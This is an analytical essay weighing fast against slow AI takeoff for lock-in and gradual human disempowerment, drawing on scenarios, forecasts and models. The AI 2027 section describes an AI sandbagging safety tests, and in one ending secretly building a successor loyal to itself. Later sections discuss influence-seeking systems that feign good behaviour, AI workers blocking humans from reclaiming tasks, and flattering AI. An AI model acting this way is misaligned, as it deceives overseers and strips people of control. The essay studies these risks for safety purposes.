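MacAskill expects lock-in even if AI does what its owners want. He thinks explosive growth would make society "race" through many of the technologies that allow lasting control, such as AI-run enforcement, an end to ageing, and the design of new minds. He expects this to take years or decades, which is much longer than months.

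But a leader could reach lock-in escape velocity, where each period in power is long enough to secure a longer one, before most of these technologies existed. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government use ten secure years in power to secure another twenty, and then forty. In a fast takeoff, a few months might determine who gets the first ten years.

He gives several reasons why the winners would try to stay in power. Rapid change would threaten any ruler, because new bioweapons or a very persuasive ideology could upset the existing order. Surveillance that guards against these dangers also protects the people who run it. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would have more to gain from keeping power. And people with strong political convictions might think it reckless to risk a later fascist or communist regime undoing their achievements.

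MacAskill's historical examples, including the Albigensian Crusade and Stalin's purges, are good evidence that rulers often try to crush their opponents. But a list of purges leaves out leaders who gave up power when they could have kept it, and MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might give up power.

### A scenario: October 2027

In 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings. It is detailed enough to show who might make the crucial decision, how quickly, and with what information, but it isn't evidence of what will happen.

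In the story, by September 2027 the leading American company, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Algorithms advance as much in a week as they used to in a year. Researchers then find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety tasks, as though it had been holding back. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and AI takeover. None of this is conclusive. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but a Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

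In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause, but neither gets to decide. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which hears from worried and less worried researchers. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

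AI 2027 has two endings, and which one happens depends on two committee members' votes. If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests. In that ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, about three months after the first warning signs.

The committee has about a month to decide, and in that month algorithms advance as much as they would have in roughly four years at the old pace. A two-month pause would give up more than eight years of such progress, which looks like a very large sacrifice even to members who take the warnings seriously. Those who want to continue can truthfully say the evidence is inconclusive, but researchers can get better evidence only if there is a delay. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who help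 question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down as a result, but loses its lead because of the slowdown.

The vote doesn't settle everything, even in such a fast takeoff. In the slowdown ending, at least four more junctures follow between November 2027 and July 2028:

- The committee decides who may change the AI's basic instructions.
- The president chooses to try to defeat China rather than compromise.
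- The committee gives both main parties equal access to AI in the election campaign.
- The United States and China agree a treaty, which their AI systems have largely negotiated.

The important decisions are therefore spread over most of a year, but a very small committee, with ten to twenty members after its expansion, makes most of them. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

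Much of this depends on having one clear front-runner. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. If capability doubled every month, OpenBrain would be twice as capable as either competitor, and a pause by its own committee would barely slow them.

### Hanson's objection and agreements among several powers

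Hanson doubts that anyone could win in this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he disputes that immortal AI would let one set of values rule forever. Immortal beings could compete with each other, so immortality doesn't lead to a takeover. It doesn't keep values stable either, since firms and nations can outlive their members and still change what they stand for. Lock-in would require one power to take over and hold its values fixed, and the only route he sees to this is Bostrom's, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world.

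He finds that route implausible because he thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, so a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to improve thousands of components faster than everyone else combined. *Foom & Doom 1*, by contrast, predicts a new kind of AI that might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, an amount one small group could do. A commenter on the same post replies that such a system would still take time to pass through the range of human ability, and would first appear on a very large computing cluster.

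Hanson's objection is strongest against a small, isolated project and weaker against OpenBrain, which in the story starts with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and can draw on state support.

MacAskill's later essay for Forethought describes how lock-in could happen without a single winner. Several countries could each use AI to enforce a fixed constitution at home. Two countries could also make a binding treaty, provided each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI was built to uphold it. Verification would require much better methods for examining an AI's goals, but both sides might want such a treaty to avoid war.

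The possibility of lock-in by treaty is a good reply to the claim that lock-in needs a world takeover, but it weakens the case for lock-in within months. Countries would need time to negotiate a treaty and inspect each other's systems, and they could do this in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. In *AI 2027*, replacing the chips in the United States and China takes several months after the two countries agree.

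Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself cause lock-in. If a government set up an emergency committee to prevent an AI takeover, the committee might never give up its authority.

### What remains open after a software takeoff

AI could become superhuman at thinking well before it could build much. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra describes a classic fast-takeoff view in which AI goes far beyond human ability within months while physical technology barely improves. In this view, the AI then needs only months, weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries.

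*AI 2027* allows more time for factories. It estimates that converting a tenth of American car production would yield about 100,000 robots a month, and that a self-sufficient robot economy would take about a year to double. Large robot armies would therefore arrive after the first superintelligence, so decisions about who builds and commands them could also come later.

Decisions about space might come even later. MacAskill calculates that the Sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. But somebody would first have to build the industry to capture and use that energy.

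People can use these later windows only if they still control the AI or have something to bargain with. In the ending where the committee keeps Agent-4, people keep approving new factories, weapons and robot zones for more than two years, but by then they rely on advice from AI systems working against them, so their approval changes little. In the slowdown ending, the American government still controls its AI and can bargain with China over weapons and space. A fast software takeoff could therefore leave the physical decisions for later, but who makes them might depend on what happened in the first few months.

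### The case for preferring a fast takeoff

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the fullest version of the argument that speed could be an advantage. More intelligent systems would act with more information, insight and skill, so an intelligence explosion need not be as chaotic as the nuclear chain reaction people often compare it to. If the first systems had the right values and kept them, a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days would quickly produce very competent systems that could introduce changes more carefully than weaker ones would. A slow takeoff would leave the world for longer with AI powerful enough to cause upheaval but not good at managing it.

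The paper also accepts that a slower takeoff may let people intervene if the first systems have serious flaws. The choice therefore depends on how much speed would reduce the chance of getting the design right. Suppose a successful fast takeoff is worth 100, a successful slow one is worth 90 because it causes more disruption, and failure is worth nothing. If a slow takeoff has a 60 per cent chance of success, a fast one is better only if its chance is above 54 per cent, so a drop of only six percentage points would cancel the benefit of a smoother transition.

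Good design wouldn't settle every political question either. In the paper's example, two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples, but may well quarrel if there is only one. Very capable AI could make many things plentiful, but it could not give two rival governments sole authority over the same territory. In a takeoff that lasted a few days, the systems would have to resolve such conflicts according to whatever their designers had decided beforehand.

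## The case that a slow takeoff gives many smaller chances to correct course

In a slow takeoff, people would live with powerful AI for years before anyone could build a system able to overpower them. They could watch how it behaved, argue about it, vote on it and repeal laws that had worked badly, so no committee would have to get everything right in a month. This is the main reason to think a slow takeoff is safer, but it assumes that people would use the extra years well and that many small decisions are less dangerous together than one large one.

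### Weaker AI would change the world first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument for expecting a slow takeoff. Somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any incredibly intelligent AI first, because it is easier to work out how to build. That version would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Christiano suggested that AI might produce annual growth of 50 per cent before it produced 100 per cent, with years between the two.

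If Christiano is right, a would-be winner would face rivals with AI nearly as good as its own. Governments would have had some experience of powerful AI, and researchers would have had time to try different approaches to safety. He did not think this made the outcome safe. A takeoff that is slow by his output test could still take only a few years, and he warned that people could easily fail to use that time unless they prepared.

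In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much the slightly worse version would matter. Yudkowsky accepts that it will exist but doubts that it will have nearly the same effects. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, but the original AlphaFold was not. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

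Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could leap when something else changed. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small number of genes made a chimpanzee-like brain far more general, so AI researchers might also find a small change with a very large effect. Christiano's answer seems strongest for abilities that customers pay for and weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to sell, such as hiding a plan from the system's operators.

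Christiano's forecast may have changed since his 2018 argument. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) links to a later interview with him to support the view that automated AI research will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human.

### What people could do with the extra time

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared fast takeoffs, in which AI goes from near-human to far beyond people in almost all areas within months, weeks or days, with slow takeoffs that last years or decades. They preferred slow takeoffs, largely because people would do much more work on safety. Before a takeoff, researchers have to guess what form dangerous systems will take, so some of their work will turn out not to help. During a slow takeoff, they would understand the threat much better, which could make their work several times more valuable.

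Concern would also spread beyond specialists. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine public support at least as strong as that for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Their guesses imply a very large gain, since a hundred times as much work, with each project three times as valuable, would be worth three hundred times as much in total. But a thousand researchers working at once can't always replace ten who build on each other's results. Climate change is also a mixed precedent, since decades of wide concern have not solved it.

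A slow takeoff would also probably leave several powers with advanced AI, because developers would license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are not sure that this is good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term. It would also make the world less vulnerable to the failure of any one system, including one that behaved well only until it was strong enough to rebel.

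However, having more developers gives more chances for somebody to build a dangerous system. A safe AI that arrived first in a fast takeoff would only have to stop people from building a dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, it might have to compete with dangerous systems already in use, while obeying safety restrictions that they ignored. It might not try to stop people from building them if its designers had taught it to respect other people's freedom to do research.

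Cotton-Barratt and Ord want people to make a slow takeoff more likely wherever they can, but they think today's safety research should mostly prepare for a fast one. Few people would have time to work on safety during a fast takeoff, so each piece of research done beforehand would matter more.

### The value of a month during takeoff

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written that many people at the company think the safest combination is for AGI to arrive soon, followed by a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its authors don't fully accept it. They argue that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. In a slow takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of imagining them. Lawmakers, who often act only after something has happened, would have events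 to respond to. The public would learn from use what AI does well and badly.

It could therefore make sense to accept a takeoff that starts months earlier if it also lasts months longer. If developers hold back now, unused computing power may build up, creating what is called a compute overhang. When they start again, they could use it all at once, and AI capabilities would jump. If they instead used the computing power as it became available, AGI would come sooner but progress would be smoother.

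One commenter on the post guesses that a delay that gained six months now would lose about three months later. The delay would then do more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thinks time during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case the delay would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30 pre-takeoff months. Nobody has measured the time lost or its relative value. The value of a month also depends on who uses it, since a safety team can act much faster than a legislature.

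Another commenter objects that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. This is a serious problem for the argument. A company that speeds up now certainly uses up some of the time before AGI, but it gets more time later only if an overhang would otherwise have caused a jump. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to want better evidence than two guesses, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

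### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long series of decision points even if the capability takeoff is fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

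Their main precedent is electricity. Productivity statistics showed little benefit from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently. Safety concerns slow adoption further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction but needed more than two decades, because developers could not let large numbers of unsafe cars practise on public roads.

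Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that the long chain of causes between capability and social impact gives people "many points of leverage". Every hospital, court or ministry that considers using AI must decide whether to do so, and others can learn from its mistakes. For example, a tool that the software company Epic sold for detecting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

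They recommend policies that build resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. These include early warning systems, better defences against cyberattacks, and more technical expertise in government. They reject policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because everything then depends on those few developers. A single leak, or a cheaper way to train models, could undo the arrangement.

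Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are a gamble on a slow takeoff. They favour open releases of models, which promote competition, but accept that such releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Spreading AI widely helps to prevent any one group from dominating if there will be many junctures, but it could give more people the means to cause a disaster if there will be only one. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course, but governments can't recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

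Their recent statements leave more room for an exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the framework is correct unless and until a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In a separate note, Narayanan welcomes the need for human involvement because it gives people points at which to check what AI is doing. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove those points, and he thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

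Slow adoption also offers little protection against people who want to do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that defenders can still prepare, but call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. This is a large exception for lock-in, because a faction that used AI to seize power would be an attacker in this sense and could act long before most hospitals had changed how they worked.

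*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Yudkowsky points out that it makes little difference whether an AI designs a vaccine in an hour or a day when most of the delay is bureaucratic. Such delays give people more chances to correct how they use AI, but they could also hide a fast capability takeoff.

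### Twenty small junctures compared with one large one

Even if a slow takeoff brings many small junctures, they might be more dangerous in total than a single large one. Suppose a fast takeoff has one juncture, with a 30 per cent chance of a lasting error, meaning a bad decision that nobody ever reverses. A slow takeoff has twenty junctures, each with a 3 per cent chance of an error that will last unless someone corrects it in time. If nobody corrects any, the chance of at least one lasting error in the slow takeoff is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent, which is higher than 30 per cent even though each decision carries a tenth of the risk.

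But the main attraction of small steps is that people can undo some of them. If they correct half of the errors in time, the chance of a lasting error falls to 1.5 per cent at each juncture and 26 per cent overall. The slow takeoff is exactly as risky as the fast one when the share of errors corrected, c, satisfies this equation:

1 − (1 − 0.03 × (1 − c))^20 = 0.30

The solution is about 0.41, so people have to correct about 41 per cent of errors to break even. These numbers are invented, and the result changes a good deal with the risk at each juncture:

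| Chance of an error at each of 20 junctures | Chance of at least one lasting error, none corrected | With half corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% |
| 2% | 33% | 18% |
| 3% | 46% | 26% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% |

With no correction at all, the slow takeoff is safer only if the risk at each juncture is below about 1.8 per cent.

The comparison so far assumes that one small error is as bad as one large error. Suppose instead that each small juncture settles a twentieth of what the large one would. If nobody corrects any errors, the average number is 20 × 0.03, or 0.6, so the average loss is 3 per cent of what is at stake, compared with 30 per cent in the fast takeoff. If losses add up, the slow takeoff has the lower average loss unless a small error does at least half as much damage as the large one. A small error could do that much damage if, for example, it gave a faction control of the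 army's AI and so allowed it to settle the remaining questions alone.

### When one error affects another

The 46 per cent figure assumes that an error at one juncture doesn't change the chance of errors at the others. But the same officials might make many of the decisions and rely on the same tests of AI systems. If these tests are equally likely to work, so that no juncture goes wrong, or not to work, so that each carries a 6 per cent risk, the average risk at each juncture is still 3 per cent. The chance of at least one lasting error, however, falls to 35 per cent, because the errors are concentrated in the case where the tests don't work. In that case, the chance is 71 per cent.

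People would be slow to discover whether the tests work. After ten junctures without an error, the probability that they don't work would have fallen only from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. Ten successes in a row would probably reassure the public much more than this drop justifies.

Early errors can also make later ones more likely. A government that becomes dependent on one AI company may ask that company how to regulate AI. If the early error lasts, the further errors it causes don't change the chance of at least one lasting error, because one has already happened. A corrected error can raise that chance if it leaves damage, such as lost trust or the departure of capable staff. Suppose people correct half of all errors, but the first corrected error raises the risk at every later juncture from 3 per cent to 9 per cent. The overall chance of a lasting error then rises from 26 per cent to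 31 per cent, which eliminates the slow takeoff's advantage.

Learning from errors has the opposite effect, but the benefit is limited. Even if correcting the first error taught people to avoid every later one, the overall chance of a lasting error would fall only from 26 per cent to 23 per cent, because the first error would still have an even chance of lasting. People would gain more if they also learned from near misses and from other countries' mistakes, since they could then improve before making a serious error of their own.

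### Small steps and clear thresholds

The risk at each step depends partly on how carefully people examine it, and they may examine a small step less carefully than a large one. Physicists working on the first atomic bombs asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely. When some people feared that a new collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could destroy the Earth, physicists formally reviewed its safety and found no basis for the fear. Both cases had a clear threshold, the first explosion or the first high-energy collisions, so people knew what to ask and when they needed an answer.

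A slow takeoff might never present such a threshold. Each new model would be only a little more capable than one that millions of people already used, and its developer could truthfully say that the last one had caused no catastrophe. Nobody would have to justify the total increase in capability from the first model to the twentieth. By then, businesses and public services might also depend on AI so much that they would resist scaling it back. People have sometimes given up a technology voluntarily, but mostly when it was doing visible harm or when they lost little by giving it up.

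Two reviews are weak evidence that clear thresholds make people careful. Both reached reassuring conclusions, so they don't show that anyone would have cancelled the project after a worrying one. The atmospheric review concluded that ignition was unlikely but did not rule it out, and the work went ahead. A fast takeoff also might not have a clear threshold. In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide on inconclusive evidence, and a secret project might face no outside review.

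In a slow takeoff, a serious accident short of catastrophe could make people more careful, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. But many AI failures would be harder to see than a reactor fire. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand, so a calculator that was occasionally and slightly wrong could go unnoticed for a long time. Errors by an AI adviser that had been right for years could go unnoticed in the same way.

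Supporters of a slow takeoff can reply that small steps are easier to understand and reverse. The claim that they are easier to understand is convincing, because engineers who change a system slightly can compare it with a version they already know, and a small change is less likely to introduce an entirely new danger. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have, and developers fixed the problem in later systems.

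Whether an error is reversed depends much more on who benefits from it. Everyone could see the chatbot's behaviour, one company could change it, and nobody gained from leaving it as it was. If a ministry used AI to watch journalists, the officials who benefited would defend the programme and could use it against their critics. A 41 per cent correction rate may therefore be easy to reach for technical faults and very difficult for political ones, which are more likely to cause lock-in.

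Governments could make up for some of this. Reviewers could compare each new system with one from two years earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor, so that they also see the accumulated change. Laws that give AI systems authority over people could expire after a fixed period unless the legislature renewed them. The burden of winning a vote would then fall on the people who benefit from a mistake rather than on its critics.

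## The case that control can be lost gradually, with no decisive moment

In a slow, continuous takeoff, people might lose control through thousands of routine choices, as when a bank automates its lending or a ministry lets AI draft its regulations. Each choice could be sensible and easy to reverse on its own, and there might be no vote, coup or accident to mark when they lost control. Comparing twenty junctures with one assumes that people recognise a juncture when it comes, and in this case they might not.

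### Why institutions take account of people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this process gradual disempowerment. They argue that it could happen even if AI improves only in small steps and no system tries to seize power. People steer large institutions openly by voting, buying and owning things. Institutions also take account of people because they depend on people to operate, and AI could remove that dependence.

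Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend those wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, and ordinary people have less say over what the economy produces. Culture has always depended on people to spread it, so an idea that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write and spread ideas without that check. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A state that got its revenue from AI companies' taxes and ran its police and offices with AI would have much less reason to fear its citizens.

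Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and media, a public used to AI decisions will accept laws that permit more of them, and those laws speed up automation. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence in each of the three areas, on a scale of 100, and each point lost in one area costs another k points in each of the other two. The total loss in each area, L, is then:

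L = 10 + 2kL, so L = 10 / (1 − 2k)

If k is zero, people lose 10 points of influence. If it is 0.25, they lose 20, and if it is 0.4, they lose 50. If k is 0.5 or higher, losses keep causing further losses until people have no influence left. The case for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured.

People could appear to be gaining power in the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* argues that they will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone.

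The members of those teams would gain influence at first. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, people's range of actions would narrow only later, as the central systems came to exclude them.

### Christiano's earlier account

Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019), but for a different reason. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It can more easily learn how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than help them work out whether they should. Police forces that used AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them and hiding their own failures, while the public felt safer. People would correct such measures until doing so became too complicated for human reasoning.

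Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and informed people would disagree in good faith about whether the situation was bad. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

He also describes a more abrupt ending, in which training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. If many of these systems failed at once during a war or a cyberattack, people might be unable to recover. Fixing small failures promptly could make this worse, because there might then be no medium-sized failure to serve as a warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The chance to prevent such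 an event might have passed years earlier, even though the event itself would look decisive.

Christiano expects faster progress to make these problems worse. In a very fast takeoff, he thinks much the same problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory, because nobody would have had time to deploy AI widely.

### Feedback between chatbots and beliefs

Part of this argument can be tested now. Chatbots learn from what people write and prefer, and people then learn from chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

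In one mathematical model, a group of people and a chatbot estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also hears the chatbot's estimate, which it builds from everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own observations, so they count those observations twice. The chatbot then uses their overconfident beliefs in its next estimate.

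Beliefs lock in when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of people plus the chatbot. λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows on each trip from people to chatbot and back. If the factor is above 1, this confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new observations, so early errors become permanent. If it is below 1, the confidence fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, all 15 runs with a factor of 0.9 moved towards the truth, and all 15 with a factor of 1.1 settled on a false value.

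With 100 people and one chatbot, beliefs reach the threshold when both weights are 0.1, which seems very low. But suppose the chatbot gives all 100 people together the weight of one person. Then λ₁ is 0.01, the left-hand side is λ₂, and beliefs lock in only if people trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The condition also doesn't determine how wrong the final belief would be. Just above the threshold, that belief would rest on more of the early evidence and might be close to the truth.

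Qiu and colleagues simulated how this could work with opinions, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority saw everyone's views on a question taken from an online debating forum and gave back a combined view. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the group's average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9, and views were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence about the world, so the experiment shows only that the loop can produce convergence under conditions that favour it.

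The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

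| Test | Result for value-laden concepts |
|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over the year? | Fell among GPT-4 users, rose among GPT-3.5 users |
| Did the trend turn downward when a new version arrived? | Yes for all three versions on the main measure, less clear for one of them on other measures |
| Did the most active 1% of users become less diverse after new versions? | Downward on all six measures, including two that covered more than value-laden concepts, but statistically significant on only two |

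The downward turns are the most interesting result, because most other influences on what people write would change gradually rather than on the day of an update. But Qiu and colleagues don't know why diversity dropped and call their evidence preliminary. People may have learned what each version was good at and asked it about fewer things. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, and two people can mention abortion while holding opposite views on it. Even a real loss of diversity would be only an early sign of lock-in. Both models are also several generations old now.

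### How institutions change without a crisis

The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that piecemeal change to institutions can matter as much as an abrupt transformation. Their example is the British House of Lords, which began in the thirteenth century as informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners. By the early nineteenth century its membership was hereditary. It survived the arrival of democracy, but Parliament cut its power to block laws in 1911, opened it more widely to life members in 1958 and removed most hereditary members in 1999.

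Their theory distinguishes four types of gradual change. The AI examples here are hypothetical:

| Type | What happens to the rules | Possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | An AI system takes over parole decisions from a board |
| Layering | New rules are added to old ones | Judges keep their powers but must justify rejecting an AI's recommendation |
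| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect | Limits on phone tapping remain, but AI can infer the same facts from public data |
| Conversion | Officials use old rules for new purposes | A ministry uses a flood-emergency law to justify automated policing of protests |

Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of gradual change to depend on how easily opponents can block a formal change and how freely officials can interpret the rules. People who want change tend to add to strict rules and let loose ones drift when opponents are strong, and to replace strict rules and reinterpret loose ones when opponents are weak. Drift, which needs no vote, is therefore likely when a legislature is deadlocked and its laws are loosely worded.

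This explains how control could move without a crisis, but not why it would never move back. The House of Lords can still be reformed after more than a century of changes, and each major change was an Act of Parliament that people debated beforehand. Single events can also settle arrangements that had been drifting. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. The argument for permanent disempowerment therefore has to rest on the new possibility that, with AI, institutions may no longer depend on people.

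### Could people reverse course?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would start with the votes, property and public offices, and could use them to stop a gradual loss of control. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between these easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which films and books were worth making. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power.

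On this view, a few people would probably gain control while most lose it, rather than everyone losing it. The post estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is persuasive as it applies to owners and rulers. It gives little reassurance to people who depend on wages, because for them a government controlled by a few dozen people could be as lasting a lock-in as one controlled by machines.

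Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who has almost no say over how the government spends them. But the monarchy's loss of power involved a civil war, the beheading of Charles I and the flight of James II, so the example suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power and that the struggle produces obvious turning points.

Competition is a better reason to doubt that owners would keep control. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one keeps people in charge of major decisions while the other hands them to AI. If the first firm shrinks by 1 per cent relative to its rival every month as a result, its share of their combined size falls from 50 per cent to 35 per cent after five years and 23 per cent after ten. AI comes to run more of the economy even though the first firm's managers never decide to give up control. If keeping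 people in charge instead reduced the firm's relative size by 10 per cent just once, for example because it had to build an AI that reliably acts for its owners, its share would fall to 47 per cent and stay there. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether human control would set a firm back continually or only once. Governments could also require both firms to keep people in charge, though this would be harder if the rival were in another country.

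*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. By then they will understand it better and can use powerful AI to help, including millions of systems working on alignment. The post describes a scenario in which this fails, where about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs compete and people adopt beliefs that justify what is profitable. They choose AI that flatters them and dismiss more truthful systems as biased. Some of the population could plausibly behave this way, but the scenario requires nearly everyone with power to make the same mistake for years.

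Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People would also resist, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers did by striking in 2023 for rules on AI. In the equation for L, resistance would make k negative. If each point lost in one area led people to win back a quarter of a point in each of the others, a direct loss of 10 points would shrink to 6.7. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. People in one country could then learn from what happened in another.

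History gives this objection only partial support. Machine-breaking didn't stop mechanisation, and striking workers have power because employers need them, which AI might change. But Jedlička makes a good case that the process would be more turbulent than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Fear of losing control could cause a political crisis before AI could take control, and that crisis would be a juncture.

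### One long window

If this view is right, there is one long window that narrows as each act of delegation makes reversal harder, and counting decisive moments misses most of the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful test, under which the window closes only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to ever restore it. Handing tasks to AI doesn't close the window as long as people can still take them back.

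People could lose the ability to take back delegated work well before they try to. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop people from taking it back. This is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return, but people might pass it without any single system or leader planning it.

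A slower decline would still help, provided somebody measured it. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 points and falls steadily, and they notice only when it has fallen by 10. The time they then have depends on the speed of the decline and on the level below which they can't recover:

| Points lost per year | Recovery impossible below | People notice after | Window closes after | Time left to act |
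|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 3 years 4 months | 16 years 8 months | 13 years 4 months |
| 3 | 85 | 3 years 4 months | 5 years | 1 year 8 months |
| 30 | 50 | 4 months | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 30 | 85 | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |

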